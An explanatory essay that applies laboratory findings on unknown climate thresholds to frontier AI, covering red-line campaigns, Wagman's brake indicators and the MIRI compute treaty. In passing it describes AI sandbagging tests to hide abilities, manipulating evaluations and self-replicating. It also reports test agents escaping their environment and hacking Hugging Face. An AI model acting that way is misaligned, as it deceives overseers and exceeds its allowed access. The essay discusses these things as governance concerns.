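# Cooperation against AI risks whose danger threshold is unknown

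## What climate experiments found about unknown thresholds

Some shared dangers have a threshold, a point beyond which the damage becomes sudden or irreversible. A fish stock that falls below a minimum size, for example, dies out. Avoiding such a point takes restraint from many parties, each of which would rather leave the restraint to the others. Economists and psychologists have studied this problem mainly with climate change in mind, using theory and laboratory games played for real money. In most of these games, groups that know where the threshold is avoid crossing it, while groups that do not know mostly fail. The companies and governments developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may face the same difficulty, because nobody knows at what level of capability, if any, AI would become catastrophically dangerous.

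### Two kinds of game

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its basic notion is the equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium is therefore stable, but it may not be good for any player.

In a prisoners' dilemma, each player gains by not cooperating whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all cooperated. Suppose ten people can each put a token into a common pot, and each token put in costs its owner 10 cents and pays 5 cents to each of the ten. A token in the pot earns the group 50 cents but leaves its owner 5 cents worse off, so the only equilibrium among selfish players is for nobody to contribute.

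A coordination game has several equilibria, and each player wants to cooperate if the others will. Players may not know what the others will do, but talking can solve this. A focal point, an option that players expect one another to choose because it stands out, also helps. Promises are credible because a player has no reason to break one if the others cooperate. They are much less credible in a prisoners' dilemma, where a player gains by breaking them.

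Laboratory experiments on climate danger date from 2008, when Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave each player in groups of six €40. In each of ten rounds, players could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, everyone risked losing the remainder, with a fixed probability. Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues (2016) report in their review, *Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance*, that no group reached the target when the probability of loss was 10 percent, one in ten did at 50 percent, and half did at 90 percent.

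A success rate of one half is low for a game in which cooperation is an equilibrium that everyone prefers. The economist Scott Barrett thought this was almost surely because Milinski's players could not talk to one another. A 2011 experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues, which Hurlstone and colleagues also describe, provides some support for this. When the risk of loss was 50 percent and group members started out equal, half of the groups that could not communicate reached the target, compared with 70 percent of those that could announce non-binding pledges.

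### Why it matters which thing is uncertain

*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett 2013) models how a threshold changes countries' incentives in treaty negotiations. In the model, each country pays for its own emission cuts, all countries share the benefit, and every country suffers a further loss, X, if total cuts fall short of the threshold. Without the threshold, this is a prisoners' dilemma. If the threshold is known and X is large enough, a country that cuts too little while the others do their part suffers the full loss X, so it does better to do its part too. It is then easy for a treaty to succeed, because it only has to coordinate countries' expectations on the safe equilibrium, and no country gains by leaving.

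Uncertainty about the size of the loss X, called impact uncertainty, changes little in this reasoning. A risk-neutral country, meaning one that cares only about average outcomes, uses the expected loss instead of the exact one and behaves as before. Threshold uncertainty, not knowing where the threshold lies, does far more harm to cooperation. A country that reduces its effort a little then raises the odds of disaster only a little, so it saves the full cost of that effort in exchange for a small increase in expected loss. For most values of X, this puts the countries back in a prisoners' dilemma.

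In Barrett's worked example, twenty identical countries must cut emissions by exactly 600 units to avoid crossing a threshold. If X is the loss from crossing it, avoiding the threshold is worth the cost to the group when X is at least 50, and countries can coordinate on avoiding it when X is at least 421. If the threshold is instead equally likely to lie anywhere between 590 and 610, the first figure rises to only 55, but the second rises to 8,703. When X is between those two numbers, all twenty countries would gain from avoiding the threshold, but their separate interests lead them to cross it. Assuming equal likelihood also favors cooperation, because it gives the range a definite upper end for countries to aim at, which a bell-shaped distribution lacks.

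Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg then tested the theory with students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The instructions never mentioned climate. Students played in groups of ten. Each had €11, enough to buy twenty poker chips for a common project, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1.00, and kept whatever they didn't spend. Every chip in the project paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the project fell short of the threshold, each member lost €15. A separate €20, which nobody could spend on chips, ensured that no one went home in debt. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, but neither was binding.

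The table applies these rules to one player's choice. It leaves out the separate €20, and where the threshold is unknown, it gives the average over all possible thresholds.

| Threshold | The player's choice | The other nine each give a full share | The other nine give nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: 150 chips | Full share (15 chips) | €12.50 | −€9.25 |
| Known: 150 chips | Nothing | €2.75 | −€4.00 |
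| Unknown: 100 to 200 chips | Full share (20 chips) | €10.00 | −€14.00 |
| Unknown: 100 to 200 chips | Nothing | €17.00 | −€4.00 |

When players know the threshold, they are in a coordination game in which each does best by giving if the others give and keeping if the others keep. Uncertainty about the threshold is enough to turn this into a prisoners' dilemma. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each player does better by giving nothing than by giving a full share, whether the others give or keep. Yet everyone ends up €14 better off if all ten players give a full share than if all ten give nothing.

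Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, ran four versions of this game with 400 students, ten groups to each version. When players knew both the threshold and the loss, eight of the ten groups avoided the catastrophe, and in each of the other two a single player gave far less than pledged. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, nine groups gave so little that catastrophe was certain, and the tenth cut its probability to 93 percent. When both were uncertain, three groups lowered the probability, to 80 percent at best. A computerised spinning wheel then drew the actual threshold, and all four groups that had lowered the probability still suffered the catastrophe. Players who knew the threshold clustered on 15 chips each, the obvious focal point. Most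 of those who didn't know it gave nothing or only their ten cheap chips.

### How much uncertainty is too much

A range of 100 to 200 chips is very wide. The more useful result for anyone who hopes to improve cooperation by improving the science came two years later, when Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how narrow the range has to be. Avoiding the threshold is an equilibrium only if

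Qmax − Qmin ≤ X / (cB − b)

Here Qmin and Qmax are the lowest and highest possible values of the threshold, X is each player's loss if the group falls short, cB is the cost of an expensive chip, and b is what each chip in the project pays back to each player. With X = 15, cB = 1 and b = 0.05, the right-hand side comes to 15.8 chips, which Barrett and Dannenberg call the dividing line.

The formula comes from weighing the cost and benefit of a single expensive chip. Its buyer pays €1.00 and gets €0.05 back, a net cost of €0.95. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range R chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/R, which is worth 15/R euros to the buyer. That is €1.50 in a range 10 chips wide, which is more than the net cost, but only €0.75 in a range 20 chips wide, which is less. The other nine players get the same protection without paying, so the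 chip is worth buying for the group in both cases. With these numbers, the group does best in every version of the game by contributing enough to cover the highest possible threshold.

Inside the dividing line, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because contributing nothing is also an equilibrium. Outside it, contributing nothing is the only equilibrium in the model.

The 2014 experiment had 500 students, ten groups of ten for each of five versions. All five had an average threshold of 150 chips and differed only in the width of the range. The data for two of them, the certain threshold and the widest range, came from the 2012 study, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

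| Possible threshold (chips) | Width of range | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average pledge per player | Average contribution per player | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 14.7 | 15.1 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 for certain, 6 with a chance of 30 to 80% | 15.1 | 15.4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | None | 15.1 | 11.7 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | None | 15.4 | 11.3 | 46% |
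| 100 to 200 | 100 | None for certain, 1 with a chance of 7% | 15.8 | 7.7 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down abruptly where the formula predicted, between threshold ranges 10 and 20 chips wide. When the range was 140 to 160, the most generous of the ten groups bought 139 chips, one fewer than the minimum that could have made any difference.

It is debatable how much cooperation survived in the groups whose threshold lay between 145 and 155. Barrett and Dannenberg found no statistically significant difference between these groups and those that knew the exact threshold, and players in the uncertain groups contributed slightly more on average. Hurlstone and colleagues describe the same result as a fall in success from 80 percent to 40, and conclude that even a small degree of uncertainty is a major impediment. The 40 percent figure doesn't reflect that the other six groups contributed enough to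 have a reasonable chance of meeting the threshold. But with only ten groups in each condition, the comparison could miss a real difference, so the lack of a significant result is weak evidence that a little uncertainty does no harm.

The experiment is also limited because Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range but held X, cB and b fixed. Their data fit a breaking point at 15.8 chips, but would fit one at 12 or 19 equally well. A stronger test would raise the loss or make the chips cheaper and see whether the breaking point moved as the formula predicts. Experiments in other laboratories also found that uncertainty can lower cooperation, but they show less clearly how sharp the drop is. Barrett and Dannenberg list twelve earlier experiments with uncertain thresholds, most of them with five players who could not communicate. Uncertainty generally lowered cooperation in them only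 when the range became very wide. In one, when the average threshold was low, uncertainty raised contributions.

The model also wrongly predicts that people outside the dividing line will contribute nothing, when in fact they gave well above zero. Many players bought their ten cheap chips and stopped, which some explained as a compromise between the group's interest and their own. These contributions did nothing to prevent the catastrophe, because ten cheap chips from each of ten players add up to 100, and no possible threshold was below that.

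### What became of the pledges

Pledges hardly changed as the range widened, going from 14.7 chips to 15.8, while actual contributions fell by half. Pledges were therefore almost no help in predicting what players would do. The share of players who kept their word fell from 98 percent to 80 before the dividing line, then to 55, 46 and finally 18 percent after it. This decline was gradual, whereas group success fell abruptly.

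Answers to a questionnaire after the game help to explain this. Players who knew the threshold mostly said they had pledged to signal what they would really give, while those who faced a wide range more often said they had pledged to get others to contribute. Only 2 percent of players with the certain threshold said they had "not at all" trusted their fellow players to keep their pledges, compared with 41 percent of those with the widest range. General attitudes to trust and aversion to risk were much the same in all five versions of the game, so the difference in honesty came from the incentives.

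Barrett and Dannenberg later tested whether peer review could make pledges more effective. Hurlstone and colleagues report that in this 2016 experiment, groups of five played under an uncertain threshold, and players in some groups could grade one another's pledges or contributions with approval or disapproval. Grading raised pledges slightly and contributions by even less. Barrett himself proposes giving countries a reason to cooperate that does not depend on the threshold. His example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that don't join.

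### When even the odds are unknown

Students in these games did not know the threshold, but they knew its range and that every value in the range was equally likely. People seldom know that much about real dangers. Economists call uncertainty with known probabilities "risk" and uncertainty with unknown probabilities "ambiguity". *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) compared the two in an experiment with 180 students, again in Magdeburg.

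The experiment used Milinski's design, in which six players start with €40 each and play ten rounds. A group that missed the threshold lost 90 percent of whatever its members had left. One third of the students knew that the threshold was €120. Another third knew that it was one of thirteen values from €0 to €240, all equally likely. For the last third, a randomly chosen student went into another room and spread 52 balls over the same thirteen values however they liked, without knowing the purpose. A ball drawn from these set the threshold. Neither the players nor the experimenters knew the odds during the game.

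Groups that knew the threshold contributed €121.2 on average, and all ten reached it. Groups that knew only the odds contributed €101.4, and groups that didn't know the odds contributed €83.0. The spread between groups also widened, and totals in this last set ranged from €26 to €118.

Two details complicate the gloomy reading. First, purely selfish players in the second version would have contributed €40 or less in total, but the groups came close to €100, the sum that maximises a group's expected earnings. That sum still leaves a 54 percent chance of missing the threshold, so the groups succeeded only in the sense that they contributed about as much as was worthwhile. Cooperation held up much better over ten small rounds, in which players could watch one another, than in Barrett and Dannenberg's single decision. Second, Dannenberg and colleagues call the effect of ambiguity particularly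 severe, but their regression finds no significant difference between ambiguity and plain risk after controlling for what groups proposed and contributed at the start.

In both uncertain versions, the amount a group paid in the first round correlated strongly with what it paid over the other nine (0.72 and 0.78). Under ambiguity, the proposed targets had no significant correlation with later payments. The group that finished lowest had opened with €6, and the group that finished highest under ambiguity had opened with €14. Dannenberg and colleagues explain the difference between payments and proposals by arguing that early payments are a costly signal, while announcements are free. Groups with more cooperative members may also simply have paid more in every round, and the correlation alone cannot separate the two explanations.

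### Frontier AI as a threshold problem

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, as opposed to programs built for one job, such as reading X-rays. A frontier model becomes an ordinary one when better models arrive. The danger threshold, if there is one, is the level of capability beyond which catastrophe follows or becomes much more likely. Instead of buying chips, as players did in the experiments, a developer or a state would contribute by holding back. This comparison has begun to appear in the game-theory literature. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) lists the spread of disruptive technologies such as AI, along with climate action and pandemic response, as examples of the kind of dilemma that Milinski's game represents.

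The AI threshold would probably be harder to locate than the climate ones. The range that Barrett and Dannenberg borrow for the loss of the polar ice sheets, 350 to 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, is based on evidence of when ice sheets tipped in the past. There are no past cases of advanced AI that could supply a lower or upper bound in the same way. Carbon dioxide is also a single quantity that instruments can measure, whereas a model has many abilities, tests sample only some of them, and the harm an ability can do depends on who uses it and what safeguards are in place.

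Developers may therefore know neither the range in which the threshold lies nor the odds within it, which would put them closer to the students with the hidden balls than to those who watched a wheel stop between 100 and 200. They also do not know how bad a catastrophe would be, though the 2012 evidence suggests this should harm cooperation less than not knowing the threshold. The danger may also rise steadily with capability and have no threshold, in which case a game built around one would be a poor guide.

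## The case for agreeing red lines before the danger point is known

A growing number of scientists and political leaders argue that states and developers should agree on red lines now, without waiting for anyone to locate the danger threshold. Red lines are capabilities, uses or behaviours of AI that all parties promise not to reach or allow. The argument depends on people being able to agree that an outcome would be intolerable without knowing which model would cause it.

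### The calls of 2024 to 2026

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior AI scientists from China and Western countries, produced an early list of red lines at a 2024 meeting in Beijing. In *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, the newsletter Transformer summarises the scientists' demands as a ban on AI that replicates itself autonomously, seeks power, carries out cyberattacks on its own or "sandbags" (performs badly on a test to hide an ability). The ban on sandbagging protects the others, because a model that hides its abilities could cross another line without testers noticing. The signatories included Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, and Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Because they signed as individuals, the statement is good evidence that experts from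 rival countries can agree on a list but weak evidence that their governments would.

In September 2024, a group of scientists warned in an open letter of catastrophic risks that "could arrive at any time" (reported in Fortune by Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). If nobody can rule out that the danger is close, not knowing the threshold makes an agreement more urgent.

The best-known appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, was launched a year later, in September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. It urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Its signatories want the lines to be "clear and verifiable", to build on existing rules and companies' voluntary commitments, and to hold every provider of advanced AI to the same thresholds. More than 200 people signed at first, including ten Nobel laureates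 and two former heads of state, and the total has since passed 300. Senior staff at the AI developers OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but Transformer noted that the companies' chief executives did not.

The signatories did not say where the lines should go. The campaign's managers, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and the policy organisation The Future Society, leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats, but they give examples, divided into limits on how people use AI and limits on what AI systems can do.

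| Example | Kind of limit | What it would prohibit | Precedent the organisers cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Use | Giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons | US–China agreement of 2024 |
| Mass surveillance | Use | Using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance | UNESCO recommendation of 2021, which 193 states adopted |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Deploying AI that helps people develop such weapons | Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions |
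| Self-replication | Behaviour | Developing AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without human authorisation | Agreement among Chinese and American scientists |
| Termination | Behaviour | Developing AI that people cannot shut down at once if they lose control of it | Universal Guidelines for AI, 2018 |

Limits on how AI is used largely avoid the problem of the unknown threshold. A ban on giving AI control of nuclear weapons applies to a weak model as much as to a strong one, so states can adopt it without estimating where the danger begins. A ban on self-replicating AI is harder to apply, because someone has to judge what a particular model can do.

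The organisers suggest that by the end of 2026 either a General Assembly resolution could invite negotiations, or a group of willing states could announce the start of talks on a binding treaty. Either step would begin the bargaining, whereas the signatories asked for working limits by the same date. Even these first steps look unlikely to happen on time. Six countries and ten companies signed the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) in November, but it has no shared risk limits, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was asking states to create a global safety framework within a year, Euronews reported in *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026).

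Serving leaders took up part of the idea on 21 September 2026, when President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Twenty-two leaders signed at first, from the European Union and twenty countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. They pointed to recent cases of AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". Two months earlier, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to The Straits Times article *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

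The leaders made three demands:

- Companies should publish safety protocols, with mandatory testing before a model's release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should develop common standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that all regions have access to scientific expertise.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

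Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Under the third demand, governments would meet if a model crossed a threshold. This is weaker than a red line because they could then allow development to continue. The call is also not binding and does not specify any thresholds, as Hindustan Times pointed out in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, did not sign it.

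### Why act before the science is settled

The argument for early red lines starts from the shared interest of even hostile governments in avoiding disasters that cross borders. States can therefore agree on red lines without first settling their other disputes about AI. The organisers of the Global Call describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree" for this reason, and Prime Minister Lawrence Wong of Singapore gave much the same reason for signing the leaders' call.

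The organisers' evidence for this is mostly historical. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention both date from the Cold War, and the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. The organisers also mention the Mine Ban Treaty and the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which smaller states concluded without the largest military powers. These cases are good evidence that rivals can reach agreements. They are less useful for unknown thresholds, because negotiators already knew what a nuclear bomb or a nerve agent could do. The treaties concluded without the largest military powers are also a doubtful model for frontier AI, because a limit that American and Chinese developers ignored would not restrain the most capable models.

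There is some newer evidence that people from different countries would choose similar lines. The organisers held six workshops in five countries and report that the same six areas of risk came up independently in every one:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

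People who attend workshops on red lines probably agree with one another more than their governments do, so agreement among them is little more than a hopeful sign.

In March 2026, The Elders, a group of former political leaders, signed a declaration with AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng. It rejected the view, which some governments may hold, that competition with a rival matters more than a shared danger. The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) also rejects the claims that AI moves too quickly to regulate and that companies will regulate themselves. It calls all three claims "misleading" and insists that nothing about AI's development is inevitable, but it gives little argument against a government's belief that it can win the race safely.

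A shared interest is not much use if each side has to guess what the other will tolerate. A public red line tells developers, before they train a model, what others will treat as going too far, and it gives everyone the same definition of a violation. Game theorists would call such a line a focal point. The need for one became clearer in September 2026, when the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, compares this channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which it says worked because both sides understood what a nuclear incident looked like. There is no shared definition of an AI incident, so neither government can be sure when to use the channel or what it owes the other.

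Limits that companies set themselves do not solve this problem. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, leading developers promised to set out thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. Each company wrote its own definitions, so rivals cannot easily tell whether their "critical" levels mean the same thing. The organisers of the Global Call want governments to harmonise these definitions in a treaty, so that a company cannot escape them by moving to a country with looser rules. Guterres has likewise warned of a "race to the bottom on AI safety" (*UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, Asianet Newsable, 2026).

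Finally, the organisers believe that waiting could leave "less room, both technically and politically". On the technical side, they cite expert forecasts in a 2024 Google DeepMind evaluation that AI might be able to replicate and spread on the internet as early as late 2025, with a median forecast of 2027. If the forecasters are roughly right, there is little time to write definitions and build tests before they are needed.

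Politically, a ban is easier to agree before developers know who would gain from breaking it. Suppose two developers are equally likely to be the first to build a model beyond some limit. The first gains 10, but its model causes expected harm worth 8 to each of them. Before either knows who will win, the race is worth 0.5 × 10 − 8 = −3 to each, so both would sign a ban. Once one of them is about to win, it expects 10 − 8 = 2 from going ahead and will refuse to sign. The other now expects to lose 8 and wants the ban, but can no longer get it.

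This reasoning only works while the rivals are unsure who is ahead, because a country confident of its lead is already in the winner's position. Transformer expected American opposition to be the main obstacle to the 2025 call, which fits this pattern, although the Trump administration's stated objections were to burdensome regulation, vague codes of conduct and the influence of Chinese companies.

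### Agreeing when to brake

A drawback of drawing a red line at a dangerous capability is that a developer may discover the capability only after building it. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposes setting the agreed limits earlier. She previously chaired Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering.

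Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, begins with a problem both governments face. If American developers slow down and Chinese ones do not, the United States may lose its advantage in a technology that could be the most important of the century. If China restrains its developers but suspects that American ones are advancing in secret, it has a strong reason to break the agreement. Each government will therefore restrain its developers only if it is confident that the other is doing the same. The two are unlikely to agree soon on privacy, censorship, military uses of AI or the values it should serve, but Wagman thinks they don't need to. Neither benefits from losing control of systems that can replicate, speed up the development of their own successors, evade oversight or enable catastrophic biological or cyber harm.

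She advises governments not to bargain over a permanent speed limit for AI, but to "negotiate when to brake". They would agree in advance on warning indicators, which could include:

- rapid growth in how much AI research AI does on its own
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate their evaluations, the tests of what they can do and how they behave
- sharp movement towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
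- unusual increases in the use of computing power, which may mean that a developer is scaling up aggressively
- ways of developing AI that leave people much less able to see what increasingly autonomous systems are doing

If the indicators showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would have to slow or pause specified steps before reaching it. No one would need to know where the danger threshold is, but governments would have to decide how much growth is "rapid" and which steps developers must slow or pause. Wagman does not suggest figures for either.

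She calls perfect verification impossible. The aim should be to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that each side does better by complying. In the simplest version of this idea, a government complies if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that others detect its cheating, F is the cost they then impose, and G is what it gains by cheating. If others have an even chance of catching a violation, the penalty has to be worth more than twice the gain.

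Penalties matter so much here because, as Barrett showed with a model, fear of a disaster does little to restrain countries when nobody knows where its threshold lies. If countries agree on an indicator and a penalty for ignoring it, they know which act will be punished and how, even though the danger remains uncertain.

Detection is the harder part. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, and Wagman thinks this could provide part of what an agreement needs. But evaluators in one American company cannot assure Beijing that no other American laboratory is working in secret, and Washington would have the same doubt about Chinese laboratories.

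### The conditions its supporters attach

Supporters of red lines accept that the lines would have to be enforced. The organisers of the Global Call want any treaty to include a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification, and an independent body, appointed by the parties, to oversee it. National governments would write the prohibitions into their own law, license advanced AI systems, require safety audits and impose severe penalties. An international technical body modelled on the IAEA would check whether systems from any company or country complied. The organisers suggest that the International Network of AI Safety and Security Institutes could play a part in this.

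The leaders who signed the Call for Control also ask that stronger oversight not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. This condition matters for winning over states that have no frontier developers of their own. India, which did not sign, has consistently argued that governance must not become a way to freeze the gap in capabilities, according to The Tribune.

Verifiability may be the most demanding condition, because governments can only enforce a red line if inspectors can tell whether someone has crossed it. The organisers give the example of a ban on AI that can "significantly" improve itself without human authorisation. Inspectors would be left arguing over how much improvement is significant, and over whether an engineer who approved an automated training run had authorised everything it produced.

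## The case for stopping well short, with checks and penalties

Some people want to limit AI by something inspectors can count, which would leave less to argue about, and to set the limit so low that serious danger below it is unlikely. They don't expect fear of a catastrophe to keep rivals under the limit, so they also want intrusive checks and real penalties for cheating. They accept that the world would have to do without some useful AI.

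### A ladder in the dark

The starkest version of this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like today's methods.

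A passage reproduced in Transformer's *Book Review* describes AI companies climbing "a ladder in the dark". Each rung brings five times as much money as the one below: $10 billion, then $50 billion, $250 billion and $1.25 trillion. Nobody knows which rung is the top one, but if anyone reaches it, the ladder explodes and kills everyone.

If each rung pays five times as much as the last, a company that cares only about its average winnings will climb whenever 5 × (1 − p) is more than 1, where p is the chance that the next rung is the fatal top one. That is true for any p below 80 percent. The company also gains little safety by stopping if its rivals keep climbing. The risk to everyone else accumulates. If each new rung had a 10 percent chance of being fatal, the chance of surviving seven of them would be 0.9⁷, or 48 percent.

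*Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, on the book's website, argues against waiting until the danger is clearer, because AI could get out of control once it can automate AI research, and this might happen quietly inside a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI with the brains of primates. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's but has no extra part for being clever, so nobody could have told from brains alone how large they had to be for a species to reach the moon. AI engineers similarly can't predict a new model's specific abilities before they run it.

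The ladder analogy has a single fatal threshold with little warning before it. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* objects that experience with AI so far doesn't fit this. If developers can learn from failures on the lower rungs, the case for stopping far below the top is much weaker.

### The proposed treaty

The book calls for an international authority to monitor every cluster of more than eight of the best chips of 2024, and for a ban on publishing research into more powerful AI. Transformer complained that the book spends too little time explaining why governments should choose these measures over others. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, give a fuller defence in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a halt that could last for decades.

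The United States and China would lead the coalition, since neither can stop AI progress alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries paused but nobody else did, the rest of the world would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect most other states to follow, some attracted by access to AI infrastructure and others pushed by sanctions.

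The longer version of the paper, *An International Agreement* (2025), includes the treaty's articles. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the inspections. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could declare itself bound by the treaty without signing it, as it has done with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

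The treaty would limit the computation used to train a model, counted in FLOP (arithmetic operations):

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| Above 10²² FLOP | Developers hand over code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and need written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
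| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are low even by the standards of 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that year, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues admit that their figures are guesses. They chose low limits because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, and because they consider setting a limit too high far worse than setting it too low. The treaty would also treat any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so accusers would not have to prove what a developer intended.

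To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary declarations because they think each side would assume the other was hiding chips. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored site than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors at these sites would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

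The draft's commentary argues that a cluster below the 16-chip limit would be too slow for an illegally large training run. This is true of the highest limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, which 16 H100s would need two years of uninterrupted work to reach at the speed the draft assigns to them. But they would reach 10²³ FLOP, the limit on improving existing models, in about ten weeks, so a cheat could exceed that limit without owning enough chips to need monitoring.

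Limits on computing power also weaken as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what had once taken 27 times as much. Some advances come faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have been worth about two years of progress by itself. The treaty would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or that would help people evade the checks, while allowing narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Governments would enforce the ban through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and whistleblower programs. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The research ban still looks like the hardest part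 of the treaty to verify, because researchers don't need a data center until they test an idea at scale.

Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then any other means members had to "disrupt, slow, or impede" their projects. The book more bluntly mentions bombing data centers. The If Anyone Builds It site notes that gathering chips in declared places would make them easier to destroy if a country kept violating a treaty.

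Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up useful AI and the American lead, and would create some openings for authoritarian governments. They argue that the present course is worse, since it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They also concede that neither Washington nor Beijing is worried enough to sign, and suggest building up to the treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

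### Penalties that don't depend on the threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg, who make no claim about superintelligence, also support penalties. They describe the damage from crossing a climate threshold as a punishment imposed by nature, which fails to deter countries when the threshold is very uncertain. They conclude that countries then need to punish one another, for example through trade restrictions like those the Montreal Protocol places on non-members.

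Suppose that staying out of the Montreal Protocol saves a country 10 but costs it 1 in lost trade for every member. Once membership passes ten, every remaining country gains by joining and no member gains by leaving. These incentives hold whether or not anyone knows how much damage the ozone layer can take.

The nearest equivalent for AI is access to chips. Under the MIRI treaty, only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and members would block exports of the machines that make such chips. Countries want chips for many ordinary purposes, so losing access would hurt even a government that doubted the danger.

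The comparison with Montreal is weak in two respects. First, ozone loss depends on the world's total emissions, so the Protocol could tolerate a few holdouts, whereas Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence anywhere could be fatal. They point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from getting nuclear weapons. Second, a chip embargo would most affect countries that import all their chips, but the treaty depends above all on the United States and China. China makes some of its own chips, and the United States has restricted Chinese purchases of advanced ones since 2022, so part of that penalty is already in place.

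### How long a pause could last

Even a pause that both countries observe may become harder to police each month. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that have stopped advancing their AI, one of them six months behind the other. Their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower cheats at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen models. If it cheats a year later, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, although the visible gap has not changed. This leaves less time to discover the cheating and respond.

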